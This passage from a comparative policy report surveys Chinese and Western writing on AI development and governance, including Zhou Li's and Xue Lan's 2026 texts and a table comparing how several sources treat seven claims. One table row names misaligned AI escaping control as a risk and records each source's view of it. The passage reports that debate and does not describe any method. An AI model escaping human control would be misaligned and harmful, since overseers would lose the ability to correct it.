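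Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), surveys the technology itself and relies heavily on Western measurements. The figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the American consultancy Gartner and benchmarks that American developers also use. Zhou draws from them the distinctly Chinese conclusion that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are closing the gap with the United States while publishing their models' weights. Zhou also argues that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on growth.

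None of these Chinese texts describes several alternative futures or gives its own probabilities, so they show which dangers Chinese writers are willing to name but not how likely the writers think those dangers are. They also differ in mood. Qing Yuan complains that governance lags behind the technology, while Xue Lan (2026), in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The state of global AI governance and its opportunities"), writes that in 2026 the world moved from forming a consensus to building institutions.

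### The seven claims outside the usual exercises

| Claim | Narayanan and Kapoor | Joint statement | Threshold 2030 | Qing Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability keeps rising | Accept | Accepts | Assumed by the organisers | Accepts |
| 2. Automated research makes progress very fast | Doubt, but now want to measure it | Disputed | Largely ignored | Mentions an intelligence explosion without explaining its cause |
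| 3. A few firms stay ahead | Mostly reject, since the know-how is widespread | Ignores | Partly accepted, as concentrated wealth | Accepts for countries, ignores firms |
| 4. Rivalry erodes safety | Accept for firms without regulation, doubt for countries, exclude the military | Ignores | Largely ignored | Accepts for countries |
| 5. The first great crisis is a cyberattack or theft | Accept both as risks, don't rank them first | Mentions cyberattacks only | Ignored | Accepts cyberattacks as a present danger, ignores theft |
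| 6. Governments react late and must cooperate | Accept that regulation is slow and that cooperation helps | Wants more government expertise | Attendees found few concrete economic policies | Accepts strongly |
| 7. Misaligned AI could escape control | Call the catastrophic version speculative | Accepts that any AI might be misaligned | Only as a topic for future forecasts | Accepts |

The third claim divides these writers most, partly because they measure different things. Qing Yuan cites the World Bank's figure that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models to argue that poorer countries are being shut out. Zhou compares performance and finds Chinese firms catching up. Narayanan and Kapoor consider how quickly anyone can obtain a model nearly as good as the leading ones, and conclude that trying to keep AI in a few hands would fail. All three could be right, but only Qing Yuan's figure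 resembles the concentrated market that the British government and CFG consider likelier, and that figure measures concentration by country.
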